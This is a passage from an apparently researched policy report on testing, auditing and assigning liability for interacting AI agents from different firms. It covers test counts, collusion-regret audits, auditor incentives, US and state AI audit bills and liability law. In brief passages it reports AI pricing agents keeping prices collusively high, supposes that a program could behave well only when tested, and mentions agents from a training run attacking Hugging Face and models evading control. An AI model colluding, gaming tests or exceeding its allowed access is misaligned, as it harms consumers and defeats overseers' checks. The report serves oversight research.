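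Monitoring the live population avoids both problems, because the agents, stakes and numbers are real. But it detects failures only after they have begun.

| Method | Who has the access | Finds best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated counterparties | Any firm, for its own agent | Poor handling of foreseeable errors and attacks | Differences the firm did not imagine |
| Joint test environment | A marketplace or joint body, with the firms' cooperation | Mismatches between real agents | Rare failures and effects of very large groups |
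| Live monitoring | A platform, or a regulator with data from many firms | Herding, correlated failure and slow drift | Harm that looks normal in the data |

### How many tests are enough

A marketplace with 20 different agents has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs. If three versions of each agent are in use, there are 60 versions in total, which can form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. These figures exclude interactions between copies of the same version.

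Passing a test also doesn't rule out rare failures. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 clean runs, that upper limit is 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million interactions. Testing all 1,770 pairs to this standard would take about 5.3 million runs. The runs must also resemble real use, because repeating one scenario 3,000 times shows little about any other.

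A team of Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) when it ran 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each, or 46 million tokens per run. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take about 138 billion tokens. Some of their teams had dozens of agents, so testing a pair should take far fewer tokens, but nobody is likely to test 1,770 pairs this thoroughly.

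Common failures, however, take few runs to find. Thirty clean runs are enough to rule out failure rates above about 10 per cent, so a marketplace could screen every pair with 53,100 runs in total. That should catch gross incompatibilities, such as the two driving models that pulled to opposite sides of the road. The marketplace could then reserve the 3,000-run tests for perhaps the ten pairs with the heaviest traffic or the most harmful and irreversible mistakes, which would take 30,000 more runs.

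Shared dependencies can reduce the work. If the 60 versions use only five models and two message formats, there are at most ten combinations of model and format, and at most 55 pairings of those combinations, including each with itself. Testing one example of each pairing is a reasonable start, but it assumes that agents with the same model and format behave alike, so the auditor should spot-check others.

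When a failure has a rare trigger, auditors can learn more by causing the trigger deliberately than by watching ordinary runs. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 contains a corrupted message. An auditor would see only about three such messages in 3,000 ordinary runs. If the auditor instead corrupts a message in every run and still sees no failures, the failure rate after a corrupted message is at most about 0.1 per cent. Corrupted messages would then cause failures in at most about one in a million ordinary interactions. This estimate depends on knowing how often messages are corrupted, and it does not cover failures with other causes.

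Finally, some test runs should include as many agents as the live market does. Testing agents in pairs would not have revealed that most of them stop acting in a group of 16.

### When to audit again

If one of the 20 agents changes, 19 pairs need another look. If each agent changes once a month, that makes 380 pair tests a month, and a yearly audit will mostly describe agents that no longer exist. It makes more sense to tie new tests to events:

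- **A change to an agent.** A new model, tool, permission or message format should trigger tests of the pairs it affects. Suppliers would have to report such changes, because a deployer may not know that the model behind its agent is different.
- **A change in the population.** This could be a new kind of counterparty, a doubling in the number of agents, or one model spreading to a large share of them.
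- **A warning from live use.** A near miss or an unexplained shift in group outcomes should count even if no agent has changed.
- **Exhausted evidence.** If a marketplace can tolerate ten failures, a clean result from 3,000 runs supports only about 10,000 interactions. Beyond that it needs more tests or good monitoring data. A million monitored interactions without a failure would lower the bound to about three in a million, if the monitors would have noticed one.

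Strict triggers could lead firms to postpone security fixes to avoid the cost of testing. The rule should let an urgent fix go live at once and require the tests within a few days.

### What financial regulators test

The European Union already has rules of this kind for trading algorithms. Since 2018, investment firms have had to test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before deploying or materially updating it. Trading venues must offer facilities that imitate the real market, including disorderly conditions, and firms must certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid causing such disorder. Firms must also stress-test their systems each year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

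This makes clear who must provide the test environment and who must use it, but it covers interactions less well. A firm usually tests its own algorithm against a simulated market, without its rivals' actual algorithms, and certifies the result itself.

In a bank stress test, a supervisor applies the same hypothetical recession to every large bank and compares the results, which shows whether many banks would suffer from the same shock. In 2009, US supervisors tested 19 large banks and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. But the standard method calculates each bank's losses largely in isolation, without fully tracing how one bank's forced sales hurt the others. Passing can also be misleading if the scenario is too mild. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

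The Bank of England went further in an exercise completed in 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a severe market shock, worked out how their combined responses would affect prices, and then asked them again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not plan to make. Like the two meanings of "deadline", this mismatch became visible only when someone compared both sides' answers.

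That exercise took well over a year because people had to work out what they would do. AI agents can go straight into a sandbox, so a similar test could take days. A sensible rule for large marketplaces would have the marketplace supply the environment, as in the EU, and a supervisor set common scenarios, as with banks.

### Auditing for collusion

Firms gain from collusion, so they cannot be expected to report it when a joint test reveals it. The German petrol stations show how large the gain can be. The 28 per cent rise in margins mentioned earlier comes from a working paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues' *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). The published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in markets of two or three stations. Two of the same researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average rise at about 15 per cent in an article with the same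 title as the working paper. In markets of two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where every station adopted algorithmic pricing than where none did.

Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, although they should have if the software raised margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better. The stations' behaviour also points towards weaker competition, because a station has little to gain from cutting its price if it expects rivals to match the cut immediately. Where all local stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise.

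None of this is necessarily illegal, because US courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and two programs can arrive at high prices without one. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore propose an audit that requires no evidence of an agreement. The auditor works out whether a seller could have earned more by changing its prices while its rivals kept theirs. A competitive seller should have found most such opportunities, so one that keeps passing them up may be helping to hold prices high.

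The measure is called calibrated regret:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

Here T is the number of rounds of selling, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, c is its cost per unit, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold at price p in that round, given its rivals' prices. The rule σ replaces each price the seller charged with another, such as $60 whenever it charged $66. The auditor finds the most profitable rule and averages the extra profit over all rounds.

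Hartline and colleagues give an example that is easy to put into dollars. Two sellers offer rival products, and each buyer values each product at some amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The first seller's cost is $10, and it can recognise buyers who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30, and charges everyone else $66 to match its rival. Suppose its only possible prices are $30, $60 and $66. For every 1,000 buyers, the results are roughly:

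| Buyers | Price | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 who value both products at $50 or less | $30 | 100 | $2,000 |
| The other 750, at the price charged | $66 | 282 | $15,800 |
| The other 750, if the seller undercut its rival | $60 | 342 | $17,100 |

Undercutting would have earned the seller about $1,300 more, so the seller's regret is about $1.30 per buyer. The seller would have passed a simpler audit that compares its profit with the profit from the best single price for all buyers, because it made $17,800 and no single price would have earned more.

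A real auditor cannot see how much would have sold at $60, and can estimate it only if the seller's algorithm sometimes picks each possible price at random. The algorithm must log the probability of each price, the price posted and the quantity sold. If it offers $60 in one round out of 20, each sale at $60 counts 20 times in the estimate. The seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target set by the regulator. With a target of 50 cents, the limit is $1, and this seller fails.

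The margin of error shrinks slowly. With three prices up to $66, each offered at least 5 per cent of the time, the published formula requires about 800 million rounds to bring the margin down to 50 cents at 95 per cent confidence. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and Hartline and colleagues leave the search for tests that need less data to later work. Until someone finds one, few sellers will have enough data for a precise result. The later *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. The auditor instead assumes the worst about the prices a seller never offered.

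The main legal objection is that a firm may lawfully keep its price up because it expects rivals to match any cut. In a 1988 case, the US judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The regret test does roughly that, since the auditor holds rivals' prices fixed. Hartline and colleagues reply that the burden is light, because algorithms that can pass already exist and sellers can easily adapt other good ones. This is a good argument for making the test a condition of using pricing software, but a weaker basis for punishing a seller that fails, because a badly designed algorithm can fail without colluding.

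Passing the audit does not prove a seller innocent either. An auditor who does not know the seller's cost has to use whichever plausible cost is most favourable to the seller. If the seller in the example could plausibly have a cost of $30, its regret falls from $1.30 to about 11 cents and, with enough data, the seller passes. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations, where learning algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and passed once the auditor allowed too wide a range of costs. An audit result also covers only the period in the log, and the same algorithm may behave differently against new rivals.

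Some collusion may escape this kind of audit. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a profitable scheme in which each seller's prices look competitive on their own, but the sellers coordinate how their prices move together. Tests based on price levels flag these sellers no more often than honest ones, and regret audits did not distinguish the two groups either. Lawful use of shared software can leave the same traces. The proposed alternative is to measure how many independent decision-makers a market really has.

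Regulators could also test pricing software before anyone uses it. Clark and Ershov suggest running it in simulated markets and flagging any program that punishes a rival's price cut. Hartline, Long and Zhang doubt that this would be enough. Their reasons are that tests can cover only a small part of the situations a program will face, and that a program could behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Simulations can still help regulators try out penalties. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a simulated regulator's penalties fell mostly on periods when AI sellers kept prices above the competitive level, and eased as prices came down. But the researchers could calculate the competitive price exactly, which a real regulator can rarely do.

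For now, the regret test is best used as a screen in markets with plenty of data. If a seller fails, or passes only on the assumption of an implausibly high cost, the regulator should examine the seller's actual costs and find out whether its rivals use the same software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software in petrol retailing. With that census, the regulator would know which petrol retailers use the same software before any investigation began.

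## Choosing, paying and checking the auditors

An auditor who discovers that two firms' agents read the same field differently also has to be willing to report it. That depends partly on who chose the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone checks the work. There are four main designs:

| Design | Who chooses and pays | Incentive | Access to systems | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | The firm | Keep the client | What the contract or a statute allows | Competent auditors |
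| Licensed verifier | The firm, from a list of licence holders | Keep the client and the licence | Set by statute | Verifiers, and officials able to judge them |
| Government examiner | The government | No client to please, but budgets, politics and future jobs in industry matter | Legal powers, plus secret intelligence about threats | Many technical staff on government pay |
| Assigned auditor | A separate body picks at random and pays from a common fund | Satisfy that body | Set by that body, if the law backs it | Enough auditors to rotate, and someone to run the fund |

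An auditor hired by the firm is the quickest to arrange, but the firm can replace one who finds too many problems. A licensed auditor who is too lenient also risks losing the licence. Random assignment removes the firm's choice, although firms may object to showing their systems to someone who could soon be auditing a rival.

The designs can be combined. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually stations at least two of its own inspectors at each nuclear plant and reassigns them after at most seven years. It recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so the plants pay for inspectors they do not choose.

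### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from audits of industrial pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. Certain plants there had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the regulator.

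From 2009 the researchers followed 473 plants for two years and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system. Under this system, they assigned each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent team repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was actually over a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard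 deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks. Smoke is also easier to re-measure than the safety of an AI system, on which honest experts may disagree. The lesson applies best to tests that someone else can repeat, such as running the same two agents through the same scenario in a sandbox.

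Replacing private auditors with government inspectors would not clearly be better. In a second experiment, the same four economists and the regulator doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's staff already knew which plants to visit, and the extra random visits found few extreme polluters. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its private auditors.

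### Boeing's delegates and Enron's accountants

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it delegated most of the certification plans, eventually including the one that covered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Late in development, Boeing gave MCAS more power and let it act at low speeds, using readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

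Pressure from the employer was part of the problem. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents who did this kind of work reported feeling undue pressure. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries also found that Boeing's documents did not assess MCAS as a complete function, and that information about it reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments. This second failure matters more for AI agents. Reviewers with more independence from Boeing could still have missed the danger if each had seen only one fragment.

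Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and by penalising managers who interfere with them. The FAA still delegates some certification work. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

US accounting reform instead left listed companies paying their auditors but changed who hires and inspects them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, and the auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which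 inspects a sample of each firm's audits and can bar a firm from auditing listed companies. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so its inspections, unlike the audits, are paid for from a common fund.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, and thin evidence does not mean the accounts were wrong. Still, 20 per cent is high for the largest firms after two decades of inspections. The selection also has to stay secret. KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection from people at the PCAOB, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

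### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main US federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), relies on licensed verifiers. It sorts the developers of the most powerful models into three tiers. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
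| Large | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register, publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor needs no licence and checks whether the developer follows its own plan. The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is hard to audit against because the verifier has to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of disaster.

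A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it will keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are firmer for the annual auditor than for the verifier. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. For verifiers, the bill leaves the details to regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. It lets the developer choose the verifier and does not set up a common fund.

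As written, the rules give the verifier strong access. The developer must provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It may impose reasonable security rules, and the verifier must describe any material limits in its report. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold unfavorable findings.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if its methods become obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it can show that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to make. This provision is clever because it gives verifiers a strong reason to be candid. It also has to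 provide most of their incentive to be careful, because the bill shields them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

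### Government review, unlicensed evaluators and state laws

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would have the government examine powerful AI models. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to them before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed the agency's recommendations.

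Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His point about clearances is persuasive, since some tests for weapons risks need classified knowledge. But capacity is a problem for the government too. The bill seems to anticipate this by letting a developer go ahead if the government misses the deadline, which means an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

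Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would regulate evaluators more lightly. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

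*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, includes comments from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, particularly because it gives the government almost no power to write detailed rules. Bullock did prefer the draft's provisions on access and on keeping auditors in place continuously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately promised outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Evaluators would see far more this way than on an annual visit. But the nuclear inspectors' seven-year limit exists because people who share an office with a company for long enough can start to see things its way, and a company that issues the badges can also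 choose which evaluators get them.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its audit section shares most of its wording with the annual audit in the federal bill, including the ban on fees that depend on the result, but does not require a licensed verifier. The first audits are due in 2028.

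California's SB 813, signed in September, provides for verifiers that developers can choose to use from January 2027, according to Sen. McNerney's office. A companion law sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers. So at the end of 2026, none of these state laws requires frontier developers to be audited.

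New York City's narrower mandate has required yearly bias audits since 2023 for software that helps employers choose whom to hire. When researchers checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide whether their software falls under the law, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Illinois avoids part of this problem by requiring large developers to register from 2027, which gives the state a list of the firms that must be audited.

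### All of them stop at the single developer

None of these laws and bills gives an auditor the right to examine what happens between different firms' agents. The FRONTIER Act places its duties on whoever trained the model. A company that buys access to a model and builds a purchasing agent on it has no audit duty, and neither does the marketplace where that agent trades. A verifier may demand the developer's records but not those of the developer's customers.

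The federal bill and the Illinois law also define catastrophic risk by the kind of harm. It must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a weapon, committing a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control. The spoiled medicines cost $10 million and the cause was an ambiguous word, while collusive pricing spreads its harm over millions of small sales. Neither kind of harm meets the definition, even if the losses add up to billions.

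Some harms between firms fall partly within a verifier's scope. The federal bill covers models that a developer uses internally, so a verifier at OpenAI could have examined the controls on the training run whose agents attacked Hugging Face, but it would have had no right to Hugging Face's logs.

The voluntary laws may be more flexible because a marketplace could ask a verifier to assess its whole arrangement, but the firms trading there would have to agree to open their records. Another bill from Gottheimer and Lawler, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals more directly with agents. It would have NIST write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such guidelines would help an auditor, but someone would still have to appoint one.

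Lawmakers could close much of the gap by requiring large agent marketplaces to undergo their own audits. The auditor would need access to the handoff records of every firm that trades there, and the audit standard would have to count many small losses with the same cause as a single harm.

### Does licensing make things worse?

One objection to licensing is that developers will have to queue for a handful of approved verifiers. At first the queue should be short, because few companies spend $10 billion on AI development in three years. The federal duty also starts only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on work. But a single such verifier is enough to start that year running for every very large developer, and it could then charge whatever it liked. Waiting until three or four verifiers have licences would be safer. Illinois allowed for the shortage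 by postponing its audits to 2028, a delay that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes as time to build up the expertise.

A shortage of auditors also makes them harder to discipline. Arthur Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms. When KPMG faced possible criminal charges over tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors settled, reportedly in part because they feared leaving only three. A government with two licensed AI verifiers would hesitate to revoke either licence, so it needs milder penalties that it will use, such as fines or a ban on new clients.

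Licensing may also favour incumbents, because an established consultancy can handle the paperwork more easily than a small research group. After Sarbanes-Oxley, more than 600 small audit firms left the market for listed companies. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that the firms that left had been of lower quality than those that stayed, so the loss was partly a benefit. Losing small organisations is more worrying in AI, because they hold much of the expertise. The federal bill lets a licensed verifier subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. This allows specialists to take part, though it may leave them dependent on large firms.

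The best-supported objection is that verifiers will compete by being lenient. Fathom (2026) expects competition to keep improving verifiers' methods, and the threat of losing their licences to keep them honest. Fathom is not neutral, since it sponsored California's verifier law, as a California State Assembly analysis notes. Evidence from vehicle emissions testing, where licensed inspectors also compete, supports the objection. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

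A rough calculation shows how much re-checking would offset this pull. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $2 million a year in profit for the next five years, or $10 million per client. If a critical report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the verifier $3 million on average. Suppose also that a verifier caught being lenient loses its licence and all five clients, worth $50 million. Honesty is then more profitable if the chance of losing the licence is above 3/50, or 6 per cent. Re-checking a fifth of all reports, as in Gujarat, would be more than enough if every lenient report that was re-checked led to the loss of the licence. If only one in four did, the chance would be 5 per cent, and leniency would be more profitable.

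Catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could prosper for years before one exposed it. The FRONTIER Act offers a better way to catch lax verifiers by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The bill makes these assessments optional. Requiring a minimum rate of random re-checks by a different verifier would make them the kind of check that Gujarat used. Assigning verifiers at random would go further and remove the $3 million temptation, since a developer could no longer drop a verifier for being critical.

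### Pooling what auditors find

Suppose one firm's auditor learns that a marketplace's "deadline" field has two meanings. The other firms on the marketplace need to know at once, but a hired auditor's findings normally belong to the client, who may want to keep them private. A licensed verifier with several clients owes each the same confidentiality. Under the federal bill, one office would receive reports on all the very large developers, and its officials could notice the same weakness at two companies. The developers would also publish redacted versions. But the bill does not require anyone to warn the other firms, and the redactions may remove the details those firms need.

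Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund is the best design for pooling audit findings, because the auditors work for the fund and it can require them to share what they find. The fund can require findings in one format and send warnings about shared models, tools and message formats to every firm that uses them. It can also assign one team to follow a sample of transactions from buyer to seller, which no single client would pay for. Government examiners could do the same if they had the staff, though secrecy rules may stop them from passing on what they learn. Warnings from either should describe the fault but omit the client's prices and bargaining limits.

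A levy would also deal with free riding. A marketplace that handles two million agent orders a year could pay for the $400,000 check described earlier by adding 20 cents to each order. The marketplace should collect the money but not choose the auditors, because the faulty field in the medicines case belonged to the marketplace.

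## Who is liable today when several firms' agents cause one harm

Audits will miss some failures, and someone must then bear the loss. In the medicines case, the drug makers lost $10 million and could sue five firms: the storage company, the marketplace, the supplier, and developers A and B, who built the purchasing and sales agents. They cannot sue the agents, because agents are not legal persons. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's guide *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. The drug makers would have to rely on older doctrines, most of them state law.

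### Negligence

Keith explains that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

The claim against the storage company is the easiest. It had agreed to keep the medicines cold, and US commercial law requires a warehouse to take the care that a reasonably careful person would. The drug makers would argue that a careful firm keeps its backup until the new part is running.

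The supplier never dealt with the drug makers, so they would first have to show that it owed them a duty. In a 1928 New York case, a warehouse burned down, and its owner blamed a water company for not supplying the hydrant pressure it had promised the city. The court ruled that the promise to the city created no duty to the owner. The supplier could similarly argue that it promised a part only to the storage company. The drug makers would reply that the supplier also sent a misleading report. Courts find a duty more readily when a firm does something harmful than when it fails to help, but a judge could still accept either argument.

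US courts often decide whether a firm was careless by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The $400,000 check described earlier would have cut expected losses by $800,000 a year, so omitting it looks careless. But the check needed all three firms, so each can argue that it could not have run the check alone. The drug makers would have a stronger case if they pointed to something each firm could have done by itself. The supplier, for instance, could have reported an arrival time.

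Causation is fairly easy to prove once the five handoff records are joined, because the loss would not have happened if any one of the three firms had acted differently. Without those records, the victim may not know whom to sue. Srinivasan points out that a company may not even know which agents its own agent brought in.

A defendant is also generally liable only for the kinds of harm it could have foreseen. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill discussed below, warned that courts may struggle to apply this limit to systems that act unpredictably. Delegation at run time makes the problem worse because no person chose the combination of agents, so nobody had occasion to consider how it might fail. For example, a pricing scheme that several agents arrive at together may not be foreseeable, even though a misread deadline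 is.

### Product liability and component parts

In a product liability claim, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The developers are the natural defendants. For a design defect, many US states also expect the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

Whether software counts as a product is unsettled. Dickinson Wright reports that courts are starting to treat AI as one, and that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

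The drug makers would then have to find a defect. Developer A can reply that its purchasing agent followed its owner's instruction to avoid needless spending. The drug makers' best answer is probably to point to an alternative design in which the agent keeps a backup until it confirms that the replacement has arrived.

Developer B has a further defence in the component parts rule, under which the maker of a sound component is not liable just because someone else built it into a dangerous product. The maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. The rule suits a valve maker whose customer designs a boiler. But Srinivasan argues that the rule assumes a fixed set of parts, while AI agents choose one another at run time.

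In the medicines case, the marketplace's orchestrating agent chose the supplier a minute after receiving the order. Developer B had no part in designing the arrangement and would probably escape liability. The marketplace is the obvious "assembler", but to hold it liable as one, a court would have to accept that a chain of agents that existed for two days was a product and that the marketplace designed it.

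### Agency law

Agency law makes a principal liable for what its agents do on its behalf, as an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work. The *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. This mostly helps victims, because a firm cannot argue that its software exceeded its authority. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own answers.

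Contracts made by software can also bind its owner. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) traces this to a 2000 federal law on electronic signatures. That law's definition of "electronic agent" seems broad enough to cover today's AI agents. A uniform law adopted by nearly every state goes further and recognises contracts between two electronic agents, even if no person reviewed the terms.

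A binding contract still needs terms with a settled meaning. In an English case of 1864, two traders agreed on a cargo of cotton from the ship *Peerless*, but two ships of that name were sailing from Bombay, and each trader meant a different one. The court would not make the buyer accept the cotton. The dispute over "deadline" looks similar, except that both firms had accepted the marketplace's terms, so the marketplace's definition would probably prevail. Under that definition, the supplier shipped on time, and the storage company would have no claim against it for late delivery.

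If each program is its owner's tool, a court can hold each firm responsible for what its own agent did without tracing authority back to the start of the chain. Srinivasan therefore overstates the problem in arguing that agency law fails when agents delegate across firms, because nobody authorised the whole chain of actions. But agency law makes no one liable for the chain as a whole. The storage company is not normally liable for the marketplace's mistakes, since the marketplace is an independent business and not its employee.

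### Joint liability

US states differ in how they divide liability when several wrongdoers cause one indivisible loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and that wrongdoer can then seek contributions from the others. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Some states mix the two. In California, wrongdoers are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as spoiled goods, but each pays only its share of compensation for pain and suffering.

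Joint liability helps a victim when one of the firms is bankrupt or hard to find. But it applies only to firms that are already liable, so the drug makers must first prove negligence or a defect against each firm they want to include. If no firm did anything wrong, joint liability doesn't help them.

Courts have sometimes relaxed the requirement to prove causation. In 1948, California's supreme court heard a case against two hunters who had both fired carelessly towards a third man. Nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye, so the court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. The same approach could help the injured party when two firms' agents were both faulty and the logs are consistent with either one having caused the harm, but it does not help when neither firm was careless.

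### California's AB 316

Under a California law in force since January 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still use any other defence, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

AB 316 changes less than it seems to. A supporters' letter to the governor, published by the University of San Diego (2025), presented the bill as clarifying what even its opponents agreed should be the law. AB 316 establishes that some company has to answer for the agents, but it doesn't settle which one. In the medicines case, all five firms developed or used an agent, so none could blame the software. But the supplier could still blame the marketplace's format, the marketplace could blame the storage company for cancelling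 its backup, and the storage company could blame the supplier's report.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) deals more directly with connected systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but not that anyone was careless. These are the rules that matter most when agents interact:

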